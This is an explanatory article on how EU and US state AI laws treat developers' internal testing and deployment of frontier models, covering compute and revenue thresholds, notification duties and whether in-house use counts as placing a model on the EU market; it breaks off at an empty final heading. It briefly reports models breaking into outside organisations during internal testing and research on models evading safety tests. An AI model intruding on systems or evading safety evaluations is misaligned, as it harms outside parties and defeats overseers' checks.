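# AI product-safety rules and developers' internal safety work: where the law draws the line

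## Rules for products and rules for laboratories: the basic terms

Product-safety law applies to goods that a company offers to other people. In the European Union it covers toys, lifts and medical devices, and since 2024 it has also covered artificial intelligence. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws for developers of the most capable AI models. To differing degrees, all these AI laws also regulate what a developer does inside the company: how it tests unfinished models, what its staff use them for, how it guards them against theft and what it does when something goes wrong. The boundary between product rules and internal rules matters because a model can do useful work, and cause damage, before anyone outside the company can buy it. In 2026, for example, models broke into outside organisations during internal testing.

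### The life of a model

A large AI model begins with a training run. The developer feeds huge amounts of text and other data through a neural network and adjusts the network's internal numbers, called weights, to improve its predictions. Legislators mainly use the size of this run, counted in arithmetic operations, to identify the most capable models. Further rounds of training then teach the model to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests.

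Staff and outside evaluators measure what a model can do and try to make it misbehave, often testing intermediate versions while training continues. Some tests consist only of questions and answers. Others give the model tools, such as a command line or a network connection, and these tests can have effects outside the laboratory.

Internal deployment begins when the developer starts to use the model for real work. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) distinguishes it from development by whether the system is already performing tasks and producing value, though only for the organisation that made it. The paper's leading example is AI that writes code and runs experiments for the developer's own research. The in-house version often has fewer safeguards and wider permissions than the one customers get. Staff may work with a "helpful-only" model, trained to comply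 with any request, and may let it read private code, write experimental code or start new training runs, none of which a customer's chatbot can do on the company's servers.

External release gives outsiders access to a model through an app, a programming interface or downloadable weights. The developer then keeps retraining the model, connecting new tools and adjusting the filters. If it has published the weights, it cannot take them back, and other people make the changes.

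These stages overlap, so customers can be using one version of a model while staff work with another and testers probe a third. Kwon and Casper point out that in-house versions may also change faster, because no customer depends on a stable version and no release date divides the changes into steps that a regulator could check. This makes it harder for legislators to specify when a duty begins. Release is the only stage with a clear date, and outsiders can see it happen.

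### Models and systems

A model is the trained network, and a system is the model joined to the software, tools and permissions that let it act. The EU's AI Act makes the same distinction in one of its recitals, the numbered explanations that open an EU law. According to ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 97 Precise definition of individual AI systems*, models are essential components of AI systems but become systems only when someone adds further parts, such as a user interface.

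One model can be used in many systems. It might answer questions in a chat window, rank job applicants for an employer, or work as a coding agent with access to live servers. The risks differ even though the weights are identical, because the damage a system can do depends largely on what its operator has connected it to.

The distinction also determines who has which duties. *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* (Teichmann, 2026) traces duties along the supply chain, from the company that develops a model, through companies that retrain it or build it into a product, to the hospital or bank that uses the result. A company that builds a model into a product becomes the provider of an AI system, even if it never trained a model. A large developer can hold all of these roles at once if it trains a model, builds it into an application and has its own staff use the application. It then has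 to work out separately which duties apply to each role.

The central legal category for models is the general-purpose AI model. The European Commission's *Article 3* defines this as a model that displays "significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. The definition excludes models that a developer uses for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market.

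### How product-safety law works

The European method dates from 1985, when the Council of Ministers adopted the New Approach. It was responding to the 1979 *Cassis de Dijon* case, in which the Court of Justice ruled that member states must in principle admit goods lawfully sold elsewhere in the Community. National authorities therefore had to accept products that they had not checked and had no particular reason to trust. Under the New Approach, as the *Blue Guide* (2022), in the Official Journal of the European Union, recounts, legislators write only the essential requirements that a product must meet and leave the technical detail to standards bodies. A product that follows the resulting standards is presumed to meet those requirements. The standards are voluntary, but a manufacturer who departs from them must show that its own solution meets the requirements.

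In 2008 the EU collected the common parts of these laws in a New Legislative Framework. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) describes its core as a set of reference provisions that legislators apply in each sectoral law to keep the laws consistent. The European Commission's *New legislative framework* page lists 30 laws that follow or build on this template, including the AI Act, the rules on ecodesign and the Cyber Resilience Act. The Commission is preparing a revision called the European Product Act. In early November 2026 it had not yet presented the text, but the Czech daily Hospodářské noviny, in *Konec jedovatých hraček*, expected the act to focus on importers of consumer goods from outside the EU.

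How the method works is easiest to follow with a single product. Take a company that makes software for sorting job applications.

The company first has to determine its product's risk class. The AI Act has four risk levels for systems, from banned practices down to minimal risk. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview lists CV-sorting software as an example of high risk. The class depends on the intended purpose, meaning the use the provider states in the instructions, technical documentation and sales material.

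Next the company must meet the requirements for that class and show that it has done so, which is called conformity assessment. Across EU product law, this ranges from the manufacturer's own control of production for simple goods to full quality assurance with a design examination where the risks are more severe. The manufacturer also compiles a technical file, signs a declaration of conformity and affixes the CE mark. It must do all this by the time it places the product on the market, that is, when it first makes it available in the Union. The Commission's *Blue Guide* therefore calls market entry "the most decisive point in time" for applying these rules.

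Supervision continues after the sale. National market surveillance authorities can check products and act against unsafe ones, and the provider of an AI system must collect and review experience from its use in case the system needs correcting. Under the *Blue Guide*, a software change substantially modifies a product if three conditions are all met: the change alters the original functions, type or performance in a way that the first risk assessment did not foresee; it introduces a different hazard or raises the level of risk; and someone then makes the changed product available. Such a product counts as new and has to go through conformity assessment again, though the manufacturer need not repeat tests on aspects that the change does not affect.

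Under two of the exceptions in the *Blue Guide*, a manufacturer does not place a product on the market when it makes the product for its own use, or when it transfers a pre-production unit for testing while manufacture is still under way. Together, these exceptions cover much of what happens to an AI model before release. However, legislators can override the own-use exception, and have done so for machinery and civil explosives. The AI Act similarly covers "putting into service" an AI system, which includes supplying it for the provider's own use, but it is less clear how far this applies to a developer's internal use. The *Blue Guide* cannot settle the point because it is guidance, and only the Court of Justice can give binding interpretations of EU law.

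Kwon and Casper argue that AI legislation has inherited three assumptions from this tradition: that development ends before deployment begins, that risk comes from use by outsiders, and that duties should therefore start at market entry. These assumptions fit the CV-sorting tool well, because it harms nobody until an employer uses it. They fit much less well for a model that has been writing its developer's code for some time before release. Critics of the market trigger also recognise an advantage in it. Once a model is on sale, users report problems and researchers, journalists and competitors examine it, so a regulator does not depend entirely on what the company chooses to disclose.

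The AI Act requires conformity assessment for high-risk systems, but not for general-purpose models. A model's provider must instead document the model, give information to the companies that build on it and, for the most capable models, assess wider risks. As in product law, these duties begin when the model enters the market, but the provider does not need a certificate. Teichmann calls the Act a hybrid because it combines market regulation in the style of product safety with protection of fundamental rights, and places duties on models as well as on finished applications.

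### Laws that govern an operation

In other fields, the law regulates work that happens before or apart from a sale. In the United States, Nuclear Regulatory Commission inspectors work on site at nuclear facilities, with real-time access to monitoring data, and oversee how the plants are run. Drug makers must submit detailed trial protocols and results to the Food and Drug Administration before and during testing, when the drug is not yet on the market and may never be.

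Kwon and Casper use both examples to show that regulators can have a view of the work while its risks are least understood. They write that AI law mostly does the opposite, requiring little disclosure about internal development and use. The drug trial is the closer parallel to testing a model, because it concerns an unfinished product whose effects the developer is still trying to establish. The reactor is a weaker comparison because no operator could hide such a fixed installation from its regulator, whereas an authority may not know that a given AI system exists inside a company. Neither comparison settles whether AI work is hazardous enough to justify the same treatment.

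### The laws and their status in December 2026

The EU AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages, according to the European Commission. Its duties for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025 and became enforceable on 2 August 2026. An amending regulation has deferred the dates for high-risk systems. *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI* sets out the reasoning behind that regulation.

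The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published on 10 July 2025, sets out measures providers can take to meet the Act's duties for such models. Signing is voluntary, but Kwon and Casper think that for companies that sign, the Code's wording determines whether internal models face oversight.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) became law on 29 September 2025 and took effect in January 2026. According to Jonathan Tam, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie, it requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents.

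New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act became law in December 2025 and has a similar scope, including models that a company uses only internally. It takes effect in January 2027, so as of December 2026 it does not yet bind anyone.

Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act on 6 July 2026. According to the National Law Review, it takes effect on 1 January 2027, but many of its substantive duties, including the written safety framework and annual independent audits, do not begin until 2028.

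There is no federal equivalent. Tam describes several bipartisan bills in Congress that would require audits, incident reports or evaluations before deployment, but none has become law. Connecticut has adopted a narrower statute on internal risk reporting and whistleblower protection.

### What a duty can attach to

A legislator who wants to regulate AI development has three places to fasten a duty.

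One is the model's characteristics, meaning what it is and what it can do. Capability is hard to measure in advance. In a recital to the AI Act, reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, the EU legislators accepted that people may understand a model's full capabilities better only after it is on the market. Training compute serves as a crude substitute for measured capability, but the developer knows the figure without testing anything.

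A duty can also arise from how the developer supplies or markets the model to outsiders, such as by opening access or advertising a use. Two companies could sell the same software and owe different duties because only one recommends it for hiring.

Finally, a rule can govern the developer's conduct, meaning how it tests, secures and uses its models, and what it does after an accident. Such a rule can apply to a model that no customer will ever see.

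The table groups nine duties by what each one mainly attaches to. The New York entry is based on Kwon and Casper's January 2026 account.

| Duty | Law | Attaches mainly to | What sets it off | Described by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assess and mitigate systemic risks | EU AI Act | Model's characteristics | High-impact capabilities, presumed above 10^25 operations of training compute | Teichmann |
| Demonstrate conformity before sale | EU AI Act | Supply or marketing | A high-risk intended purpose, such as sorting CVs | European Commission |
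| Give technical information to companies that build on the model | EU AI Act | Supply or marketing | Placing a general-purpose model on the market | Teichmann |
| Send a Model Report to the AI Office | EU Code of Practice | Supply or marketing | Placing a model with systemic risk on the market | Kwon and Casper |
| Publish a transparency report | Illinois Act | Supply or marketing | Deploying a new or substantially modified frontier model | National Law Review |
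| Summarise the risks of internal use every quarter | California SB 53 | Developer's conduct | Using frontier models inside the company | Kwon and Casper |
| Report a safety incident within 72 hours | New York RAISE Act | Developer's conduct | The incident, whether or not the model is on sale | Kwon and Casper |
| Commission an annual independent audit | Illinois Act | Developer's conduct | Being a large frontier developer, from 2028 | National Law Review |
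| Keep a disclosure statement on file with the state | Illinois Act | Developer's conduct | Developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in Illinois | National Law Review |

Only one of the nine rests mainly on what the model is, and even that one is mixed. Under Recital 97, the duties of a general-purpose model's provider apply once the model is on the market, so exceeding the compute threshold, even by a wide margin, does not by itself put a developer under the systemic-risk rules. The state laws also use compute mostly to determine which models are covered. A revenue threshold determines which companies have the heaviest duties, and each duty then depends on a release or on something else the company does.

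The Illinois Act covers both release and internal work through a single document. A large developer's written framework must address the approval of deployments, the security of unreleased weights and the risks of internal use. A developer that breaks its own published framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. The framework's provisions on internal practice are therefore enforceable against the developer, even for a model it has never released.

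## Which models and which companies are covered

These duties apply only when a model or its developer meets a definition in the law. The EU's AI Act classifies general-purpose models largely by how much computation was used to train them. Unlike the state laws, it does not take the developer's revenue into account. Its computation threshold for systemic risk is a tenth of the states' threshold for a frontier model, so a model can be subject to the EU's strictest rules for models without being covered by the state laws.

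### How the counting works

The laws count individual arithmetic operations, such as one addition or one multiplication, over the whole of training. Engineers usually estimate the total with a simple approximation:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the network's weights, and tokens are the word fragments in the training text. For each token, the network performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to calculate how the parameters should change. Many large models use only some of their parameters for any one token, and for those models the formula counts only the active parameters.

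Suppose a developer trains a model with one trillion active parameters on 4 trillion tokens. Training takes 6 × 10^12 × 4 × 10^12, or 2.4 × 10^25, operations. That exceeds the EU threshold of 10^25 but is less than a quarter of the states' threshold of 10^26. Training the same model on 20 trillion tokens would take 1.2 × 10^26 operations, which exceeds both. A model of this size passes the EU threshold after about 1.7 trillion tokens and the state threshold after about 16.7 trillion.

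### General-purpose models and systemic risk in the EU

The Act defines a general-purpose model by its "significant generality" but sets no numerical threshold. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (July 2025) provide one. A model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. The law firm Freshfields stresses in *EU AI Act unpacked #27* (2025) that this is only an indication. A model that only transcribes speech or sharpens images falls outside the definition however much computation went into it, and a model below the threshold can qualify if it handles a wide range of tasks well. The guidelines are not binding, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

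The guidelines are more lenient for small models than the Act's recitals. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, a set of questions and answers from early 2025, quotes a recital that treats models as general if they have at least a billion parameters and were trained on a large amount of data. By the formula above, a model with exactly a billion parameters would need nearly 17 trillion tokens to reach 10^23 operations.

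Both models in the example are far above that level, so their developer's main concern is the systemic-risk category. Systemic risk means large-scale harm from the most advanced models, or from others with an equivalent impact. The European Commission's examples include losing control of an autonomous model and making chemical or biological weapons easier to develop. Under the Commission's *Article 51*, which reproduces the Act's current text, a model falls into the category if it has "high impact capabilities", judged with benchmarks and other technical tools, or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

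The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 operations, even if no test has confirmed it. The Commission's questions and answers put the cost of such a training run at tens of millions of euros, based on a 2024 estimate by the research group Epoch AI.

Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, a provider can try to rebut the presumption when it notifies the Commission, by arguing that the model "exceptionally" poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. The provider bears the burden of proof, and the Commission must reject arguments that are not well enough substantiated. Article 52 sets no deadline for the Commission's answer. A company that trained a very large model on weather data alone would have an obvious case, though it might also argue that its model was never general-purpose. A company with a large chatbot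 model would find it much harder to justify an exception.

The Commission can also designate a model below the 10^25 threshold. It may act on its own initiative or after a formal alert from the Act's scientific panel, and it must use the criteria in Annex XIII. The first three, as listed in Prighter's *Annex XIII*, are the number of parameters, the quality or size of the data set, and the amount of training computation, which can be indicated by the cost, duration or energy use of training. The rest, reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, are the types of input and output, benchmark results, the model's autonomy, its access to tools, and its reach. The Act presumes a high impact on the EU market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the Union have access to the model.

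A provider that disagrees with a designation can ask for a reassessment after six months, but only with new, objective and detailed reasons. If the Commission upholds the designation, the provider must wait another six months before asking again. The Commission must also publish and update a list of the models in the category, while protecting trade secrets.

### Notice can fall due before release

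The provider of a model that meets the test for high-impact capabilities must notify the Commission within two weeks. Under Article 52, the two weeks run from when the model meets the requirement "or it becomes known that it will be met", regardless of when the model is released.

Suppose the developer of the model with 4 trillion training tokens trains it at a steady pace over 100 days. The running total passes 10^25 on about day 42. If the developer had not foreseen this, it would have until day 56 to notify. But a company that has booked enough computing power for the full run knows before it starts that the total will reach 2.4 × 10^25, so its two weeks end no later than day 14. At that point training is only 14% complete, and the model's release may be many months away.

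The legislators intended this result. The Commission's questions and answers cite a recital saying that large training runs take considerable planning, including allocating computing power in advance, so providers can know the outcome before training ends. The Commission adds that the AI Office, its department for supervising general-purpose models, expects to begin discussions with providers early in development. PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* reports that the notification has to include the estimated amount of computation and the method used to calculate it. If the Commission learns of a model that the provider has not reported, it may designate the model.

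This gives the AI Office early knowledge of a model but no veto. Article 52 does not require a provider to stop training or postpone internal use until the Commission replies.

It is also uncertain whether the duty covers a model the developer never means to sell. The Act defines a provider of a general-purpose model as someone who develops it and places it on the market, and it generally exempts research, testing and development before that point. The Commission reconciles the early deadline with this exemption by describing notification as one of several duties that apply during the development of models "intended for" the market. That wording gives some support to the argument that a developer need not give notice of a model trained purely for its own researchers. The argument would depend on whether using the model internally counts as placing it on the market.

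### Changing another company's model

Developers usually modify a model after its first training run, and other companies retrain models they did not build. The EU treats these cases differently. Under its guidelines, a model's lifecycle begins with the first large training run, and all later work on it by the same provider counts as part of the same model. Giving a retrained version a new name therefore does not make it a new model.

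Another company becomes the provider of a new model only if it changes the original significantly. In its early questions and answers, the Commission called this a difficult question with potentially large economic implications. Under the later guidelines, as Freshfields reports, the Commission assumes a change is significant when the modification uses more than a third of the computation that went into the original. For the model trained with 1.2 × 10^26 operations, a modifier would have to use more than 4 × 10^25.

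Developers do not always publish the original figure, so a modifier may be unable to find or estimate it. In that case, the guidelines set the limit at a third of 10^25, or about 3.3 × 10^24, for models with systemic risk, and a third of 10^23 for other models. In the example, the limit for a modifier that cannot estimate the original total is one-twelfth of the limit for one that can.

A company that crosses the limit for an ordinary model has to document only its own modification and the data it added. For a model with systemic risk, the company takes on all the systemic-risk duties, including notification, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*. Most companies that adapt a model to their own documents or style of customer service use far too little computation to come near either limit.

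### The state tests: computation, then revenue

AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces California's definitions in full. A "foundation model" is trained on a broad data set, designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks. It is a frontier model if its training takes more than 10^26 operations. California has no equivalent of the EU's rebuttal, so a developer cannot exempt a model above that threshold by showing that it is harmless.

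The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding successful attempts at a task) or other material modification by the developer. Later training can therefore determine whether the law applies. If the developer in the example stopped its first run at 15 trillion tokens, the total would be 9 × 10^25 operations, just below the threshold. Another 1.5 × 10^25 operations of reinforcement learning would raise the total to 1.05 × 10^26 and make the model a frontier model, perhaps well after the company had started using it.

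A "frontier developer" is anyone who trains such a model, or starts to, and whose computing power for the job, already used or planned, exceeds the threshold. A company can therefore come into scope when it starts a training run. The drafting is not entirely consistent, because a frontier model is defined as one that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations, so a company may be a frontier developer during the run before any frontier model exists.

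Companies that only use other developers' models are outside the definition. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) gives this reading of New York's law, which has the same definition, and counts companies that host models, license them or build applications on them among those excluded. The case is less clear for a company that retrains another developer's frontier model, because the modified model still builds on the original training run. However, the California and New York laws refer to the computing power that "the person" has used or intends to use, so a company that adds 10^24 operations to another developer's model seems to fall outside the definition.

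A frontier developer is "large" if its annual gross revenue, together with that of its affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the preceding calendar year. Affiliates are companies that control the developer, are controlled by it, or share a controlling owner with it. A start-up with modest sales is therefore large if its parent company's revenue exceeded the threshold, but an investor's revenue counts only if the investor controls the start-up.

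The table applies these tests to the two example models, assuming that the developer puts them on the EU market.

| Training compute | Revenue in the preceding year | EU AI Act | State laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.4 × 10^25 | Any amount | Presumed systemic risk | Not a frontier model |
| 1.2 × 10^26 | $40 million, no affiliates | Presumed systemic risk | Frontier developer |
| 1.2 × 10^26 | $40 million, with a controlling parent that earns $3 billion | Presumed systemic risk | Large frontier developer |
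| 1.2 × 10^26 | $900 million | Presumed systemic risk | Large frontier developer |

A developer's revenue matters most for the rules on what happens inside the company. In California, every frontier developer must publish a basic transparency report on release, report critical safety incidents and avoid materially false statements about catastrophic risk. Only large developers must also write and follow a safety framework and send the state summaries of the risks from internal use. A well-funded start-up that trains a frontier model, keeps it for its own research and earns $40 million a year would have to report a critical incident, but would not have to tell the state how it tests, secures or uses the model. Although a developer's resources are a reasonable guide to how much paperwork it can handle, they are a poor guide to the danger of a model that has no customers yet, because such a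 model may bring in no revenue.

The test also lags behind a company's growth. A company that earns $100 million in 2026 and $2 billion in 2027 does not count as large until the beginning of 2028.

### Where New York and Illinois differ

The bill that New York's legislature passed in 2025 covered developers that had trained at least one frontier model and had spent more than $100 million in total on training computation, according to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* (2025). An individual model had to exceed 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) reports that the final version adopts California's test instead.

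The remaining differences concern who is exempt and where the law applies. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* exempts Empire AI, a research computing consortium, and accredited colleges and universities in the state when they do academic research on AI models. The law covers frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in New York. That wording would include a model that runs on a developer's servers in New York but that nobody outside the company can use. Davis Wright Tremaine describes the law more narrowly, as applying to developers who make their models available in the state. The law also requires large developers to file a disclosure statement before they develop or operate a frontier model in New York.

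The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* has the same thresholds for computation and revenue but no exemption for universities. It defines a frontier developer as someone who "trains, or initiates the training of" a frontier model using enough computing power, and it omits California's words "intends to use". A developer a third of the way through a training run could therefore argue that it is not yet covered because it has not used enough computing power. The word "initiates" suggests that it is covered, since the word would add little if the law applied only after the threshold had been crossed.

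In New York and Illinois, the main civil penalties apply only to large developers. Smaller frontier developers still have a legal duty to report critical incidents, but the penalty clause for failing to report does not mention these developers.

### Computation as a stand-in for capability

The legislators care about what a model can do, which training computation measures only indirectly. In guidelines quoted in Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*, the Commission concedes that training computation is an "imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities" but considers it the most suitable approach for now. The Act sets a more demanding standard in a recital, reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, that calls for thresholds that are "strong predictors" of a model's generality, capabilities and risks.

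Critics object that a developer can make a model more capable without raising its computation count. If a new training technique halves the computation needed for a given level of ability, a developer can match a model trained with 1.6 × 10^25 operations using only 8 × 10^24, and so avoid the EU presumption. A developer can also use distillation, which means training a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one. The smaller model acquires some of the larger one's abilities, but on a plain reading of the state definitions, the larger model's training does not count towards the smaller model's total.

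Developers can also add capability after training. Scaffolding, the software that lets a model plan, call tools and check its own work, can make the same weights much more useful and more dangerous, and so can letting the model work on a problem for longer. Neither adds to the training compute count. The Commission partly accepts this objection, acknowledging in its questions and answers that models below the threshold may pose systemic risks through their reach, scalability or scaffolding. This matters especially for internal deployment, because in-house versions often have wider permissions.

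A fixed compute threshold can also cover too many models as training budgets grow. Only a handful of models exceed 10^26 operations today, but Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* cites projections of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Many of those will presumably be well behind the best models. California's legislature wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier, and as more models pass the threshold, the law will have to rely more on its revenue test to do that. The revenue test partly shifts the state laws from regulating models to regulating companies, a change some critics would make completely.

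The best defence of the compute threshold is that a developer can work out whether it is covered before training begins, when there is no model to test. California's law requires the state's Department of Technology to review the definitions every year and to consider whether developers can tell in advance that they are covered, how simple the test is and whether outsiders can verify the result. Capability tests do badly on the first criterion because they need at least a partly trained model. Their results also depend on how hard the testers try to draw out what the model can do. Outsiders cannot easily verify a compute figure either, but they can compare it with what they know of a company's chips and electricity use.

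In the EU, the Commission can also designate models that fall below the compute threshold. It has said that a model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive, which answers the objection about scaffolding fairly directly. The power is harder to use on an unreleased model, because the model has no registered business users and the developer holds most of the evidence on the other criteria. The Commission would first have to learn that the model existed and was unusually capable.

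The criticism is more serious for the state definitions, which give officials no comparable power. No official can use them to bring a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations into scope, however capable it is. New York's original bill partly addressed this by also covering certain models distilled from a frontier model, but the final text omits that provision. California's legislature recognised in the opening findings of SB 53 that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may in future pose significant catastrophic risk, and that further legislation may then be necessary.

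The main thresholds have not changed so far. The Commission raised its indicative figure for general-purpose models from 10^22 in the April 2025 draft to 10^23 in the final guidelines, so fewer models presumptively qualify. The 2026 amendments left the 10^25 presumption unchanged, as the version of the Act consolidated to 27 July 2026 shows. The Act requires the Commission to amend the threshold by delegated act, a form of secondary legislation, when technical progress makes this necessary, and the Commission has said that it could adjust the number or add further thresholds.

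California's first review is due by 1 January 2027. The Department of Technology can only make recommendations, so any change to the 10^26 figure or the $500 million test would need a new law. *Trust but Verify*, a November 2026 report for the Carnegie Endowment by Singer, Bateman and colleagues, lists the choice of which companies to cover among the early decisions that will shape how California manages AI risks for years.

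## When a model counts as being on the EU market

Under the AI Act, most of the duties of a general-purpose model's developer begin only once it has placed the model on the Union market. That date is easy to establish when a company sells a chatbot in Europe, but lawyers disagree about whether a model used only by the developer's own staff is ever placed on the market.

Many models are used inside the company that developed them before they are released. OpenAI's staff had access to GPT-4 for six months before its release in 2023, according to *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (2026), a commentary by Matteo Pistillo, who works on AI governance at Apollo Research, a group that studies whether AI models can evade safety tests. The commentary also cites an estimate by METR, which evaluates AI models, that in early 2026 the best internal models were on average about two months ahead of the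 best public ones. It sets out the arguments for and against counting a model as on the EU market while it is only used internally, and treats the question as open.

### The wording of the Act

Article 2(1) lists the people and companies to which the Act applies. Three of its points, set out in the European Union's *Article 2 Scope*, matter for in-house use:

- Point (a) covers providers that place AI systems on the Union market or put them into service in the Union, and providers that place general-purpose models on the Union market. It makes no difference where the provider is based.
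- Point (b) covers deployers, the Act's term for those who use an AI system, if they are in the Union.
- Point (c) covers providers and deployers outside the Union if someone uses their system's output in the Union.

Under Article 3(9), placing on the market means making a system or model available on the Union market for the first time, as its provider. Article 3(10) defines making available as supplying it for distribution or use on that market "in the course of a commercial activity", whether or not anyone pays. Under Article 3(11), putting into service means supplying an AI system for first use for its intended purpose, either to a deployer or "for own use in the Union".

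The words "for own use" in Article 3(11) mean that a bank puts a high-risk system into service when it builds a CV-sorting tool for its own recruiters, even if it never sells the tool. Without those words, an employer could escape the rules by building the tool instead of buying it. But that article mentions only AI systems, and Article 2(1)(a) covers general-purpose models only when a provider places them on the market. On the face of the text, a developer that uses its own system therefore has duties for the system but none for the model inside it.

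This does not look like a drafting slip. Article 1(2) follows the same pattern (European Union, 2024). It covers placing AI systems on the market, putting them into service and using them, but for general-purpose models it covers only placing on the market. The legislators also kept the difference when they amended the Act in July 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Union, 2026) rewrote two paragraphs of Article 2, added another and changed the definition of a safety component, but it left Article 2(1) and the definitions of placing on the market and putting into service unchanged.

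Article 3(63) excludes research and prototype models from the definition of a general-purpose model, but only "before they are placed on the market". Because the exclusion ends when a model is placed on the market, a court cannot use it to decide when that happens. If giving staff a model for their daily work counts as placing it on the market, the exclusion ends on the day they receive it.

### What Recital 97 adds

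The passage that says most about in-house models is in the Act's preamble. The European Union's *Recital 97* contains four statements that bear on them:

- An integration rule. If a provider builds its own model into its own AI system, and makes that system available on the market or puts it into service, the model "should be considered to be placed on the market".
- An exception for internal processes. The duties for models do not apply when a developer uses its own model for "purely internal processes", as long as these are not essential for providing a product or service to third parties and do not affect people's rights.
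- A sentence on systemic risk. Because of their potential for serious harm, models with systemic risk "should always be subject to the relevant obligations".
- A research exclusion. The definition of a general-purpose model does not cover a model that a developer uses "for the sole purpose of" research, development and prototyping before placing it on the market. Article 3(63) has no equivalent of the word "sole".

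A recital has less legal force than an article. Pistillo cites a 1989 judgment, *Casa Fleischhandels*, in which the Court of Justice held that a recital may cast light on the interpretation of a rule. He also cites a series of judgments, the most recent from 2026, to argue that a recital cannot depart from the provisions it introduces. He uses those judgments against a generous reading of a different recital, on scientific research. A developer could also use them to argue that the integration rule stretches Article 2(1)(a) beyond its wording.

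That argument is risky for the developer because the exception for internal processes also appears only in Recital 97. A court that gave the recital little weight would have to discount the exception too.

### Arguments that the Act covers in-house models

Pistillo begins with systems that a developer puts into service for its own use. The Act does not define "supply", and he takes it to mean making something available, for payment or free of charge. The definition of an AI system does not distinguish between employees and outside users. A developer that gives staff in its EU offices access to an internal tool therefore puts an AI system into service in the Union. If the developer built the tool for internal work, that work is the tool's intended purpose. This argument is hard to fault because it gives "own use" its ordinary meaning. The main uncertainty, which Pistillo acknowledges, is what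 "in the Union" requires when the staff are in one place and the servers in another.

Pistillo also argues that a developer's European staff may be deployers. The Act defines a deployer as a person or body "using an AI system under its authority", and he sees no limit on the kind of use that counts. Engineers in Europe could therefore qualify when they use a coding agent that their employer built overseas. A court might instead treat the company as the deployer, since employees normally act under their employer's authority. The Act would still apply if the company had an office in the Union.

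Article 2(1)(c) could extend the Act to systems that nobody in Europe operates. In Pistillo's example, a foreign developer runs an internal system outside the EU to speed up its AI research, then shares the results with staff in Europe, who use them. Under the Act, output includes predictions, content, recommendations and decisions, so a research note or a block of code would qualify. Read literally, the provision would also cover a foreign company that emails an AI-drafted memo to its Paris office, so a court would probably look for some limit.

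All of this concerns AI systems, and an ordinary coding agent that comes into scope as a system brings few obligations. The European Commission explains on its AI Act Service Desk, a help page for companies, that the Act sets no obligations for minimal-risk systems, and an agent that only writes software would probably qualify as one. Its developer would still have to observe the Act's bans and take measures to support AI literacy among staff. The practical dispute is about the model, because the heavier duties fall on the provider of a model with systemic risk. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, these include evaluating the model, assessing and mitigating systemic risks, reporting serious incidents and protecting the model against theft.

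A broad reading of "placing on the market" could bring the model into scope. Pistillo finds support for this reading in the EU's 2023 deforestation regulation, where supplying goods "in the course of a commercial activity" includes supplying them for use in the trader's own business. If the AI Act's identical phrase has the same meaning, a developer places a model on the market when it gives the model to its European staff for business purposes. But Pistillo doubts that this reading fits the natural meaning of the words. It would leave almost no difference between placing on the market and putting into service, since putting into service would add only uses unrelated to business. He also notes that the Act's definition of putting into service refers to use "in the Union", while its definition of making available refers to use "on the Union market".

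He finds the argument from Recital 97 more persuasive. It runs as follows:

1. The models that developers use in-house are usually general-purpose models, and often the most capable ones they have.
2. To do useful work, a model needs other components, such as an interface, tools, computing power and access to the company's code. Adding them turns it into an AI system.
3. When the developer makes that system available to its staff in the Union, it puts the system into service for its own use.
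4. Under the integration rule, the model then counts as placed on the market, and the developer owes the duties for models as well as any duties for systems.

The factual steps are well supported. Pistillo's example is AlphaEvolve, a coding agent that Google DeepMind built around its Gemini models. The company says the agent has made Google's data centres, chip design and AI training more efficient, including the training of the models AlphaEvolve runs on. The European Commission's Service Desk says an AI agent will typically contain a general-purpose model and count as an AI system, because it usually has some form of interface. The Commission describes its views on agents as preliminary.

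This argument is stronger than the broad reading because it does not require a court to redefine "market". The legislators wrote the integration rule to include systems that a provider puts into service, which by definition can happen without a sale. The rule could also explain why Article 2(1)(a) does not mention putting models into service. Pistillo speculates that the legislators may have seen no need for those words. Apollo Research's *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025) summarizes an earlier version of his analysis and relies on the same rule to reject the view that in-house models are outside the Act.

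Pistillo also argues that excluding in-house general-purpose models together with the systems built on them would have an odd result. The Act would still apply to an internal system built on a narrower model, such as one that predicts the shapes of proteins, although that system is likely to be less dangerous. This argument is weaker, because a court could avoid that result by excluding the model but still covering the system built on it. Pistillo also acknowledges that the result might be consistent with the Act's design, since other commentators have described the duties for model providers as a "light" version of those for systems.

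### Arguments that only release counts

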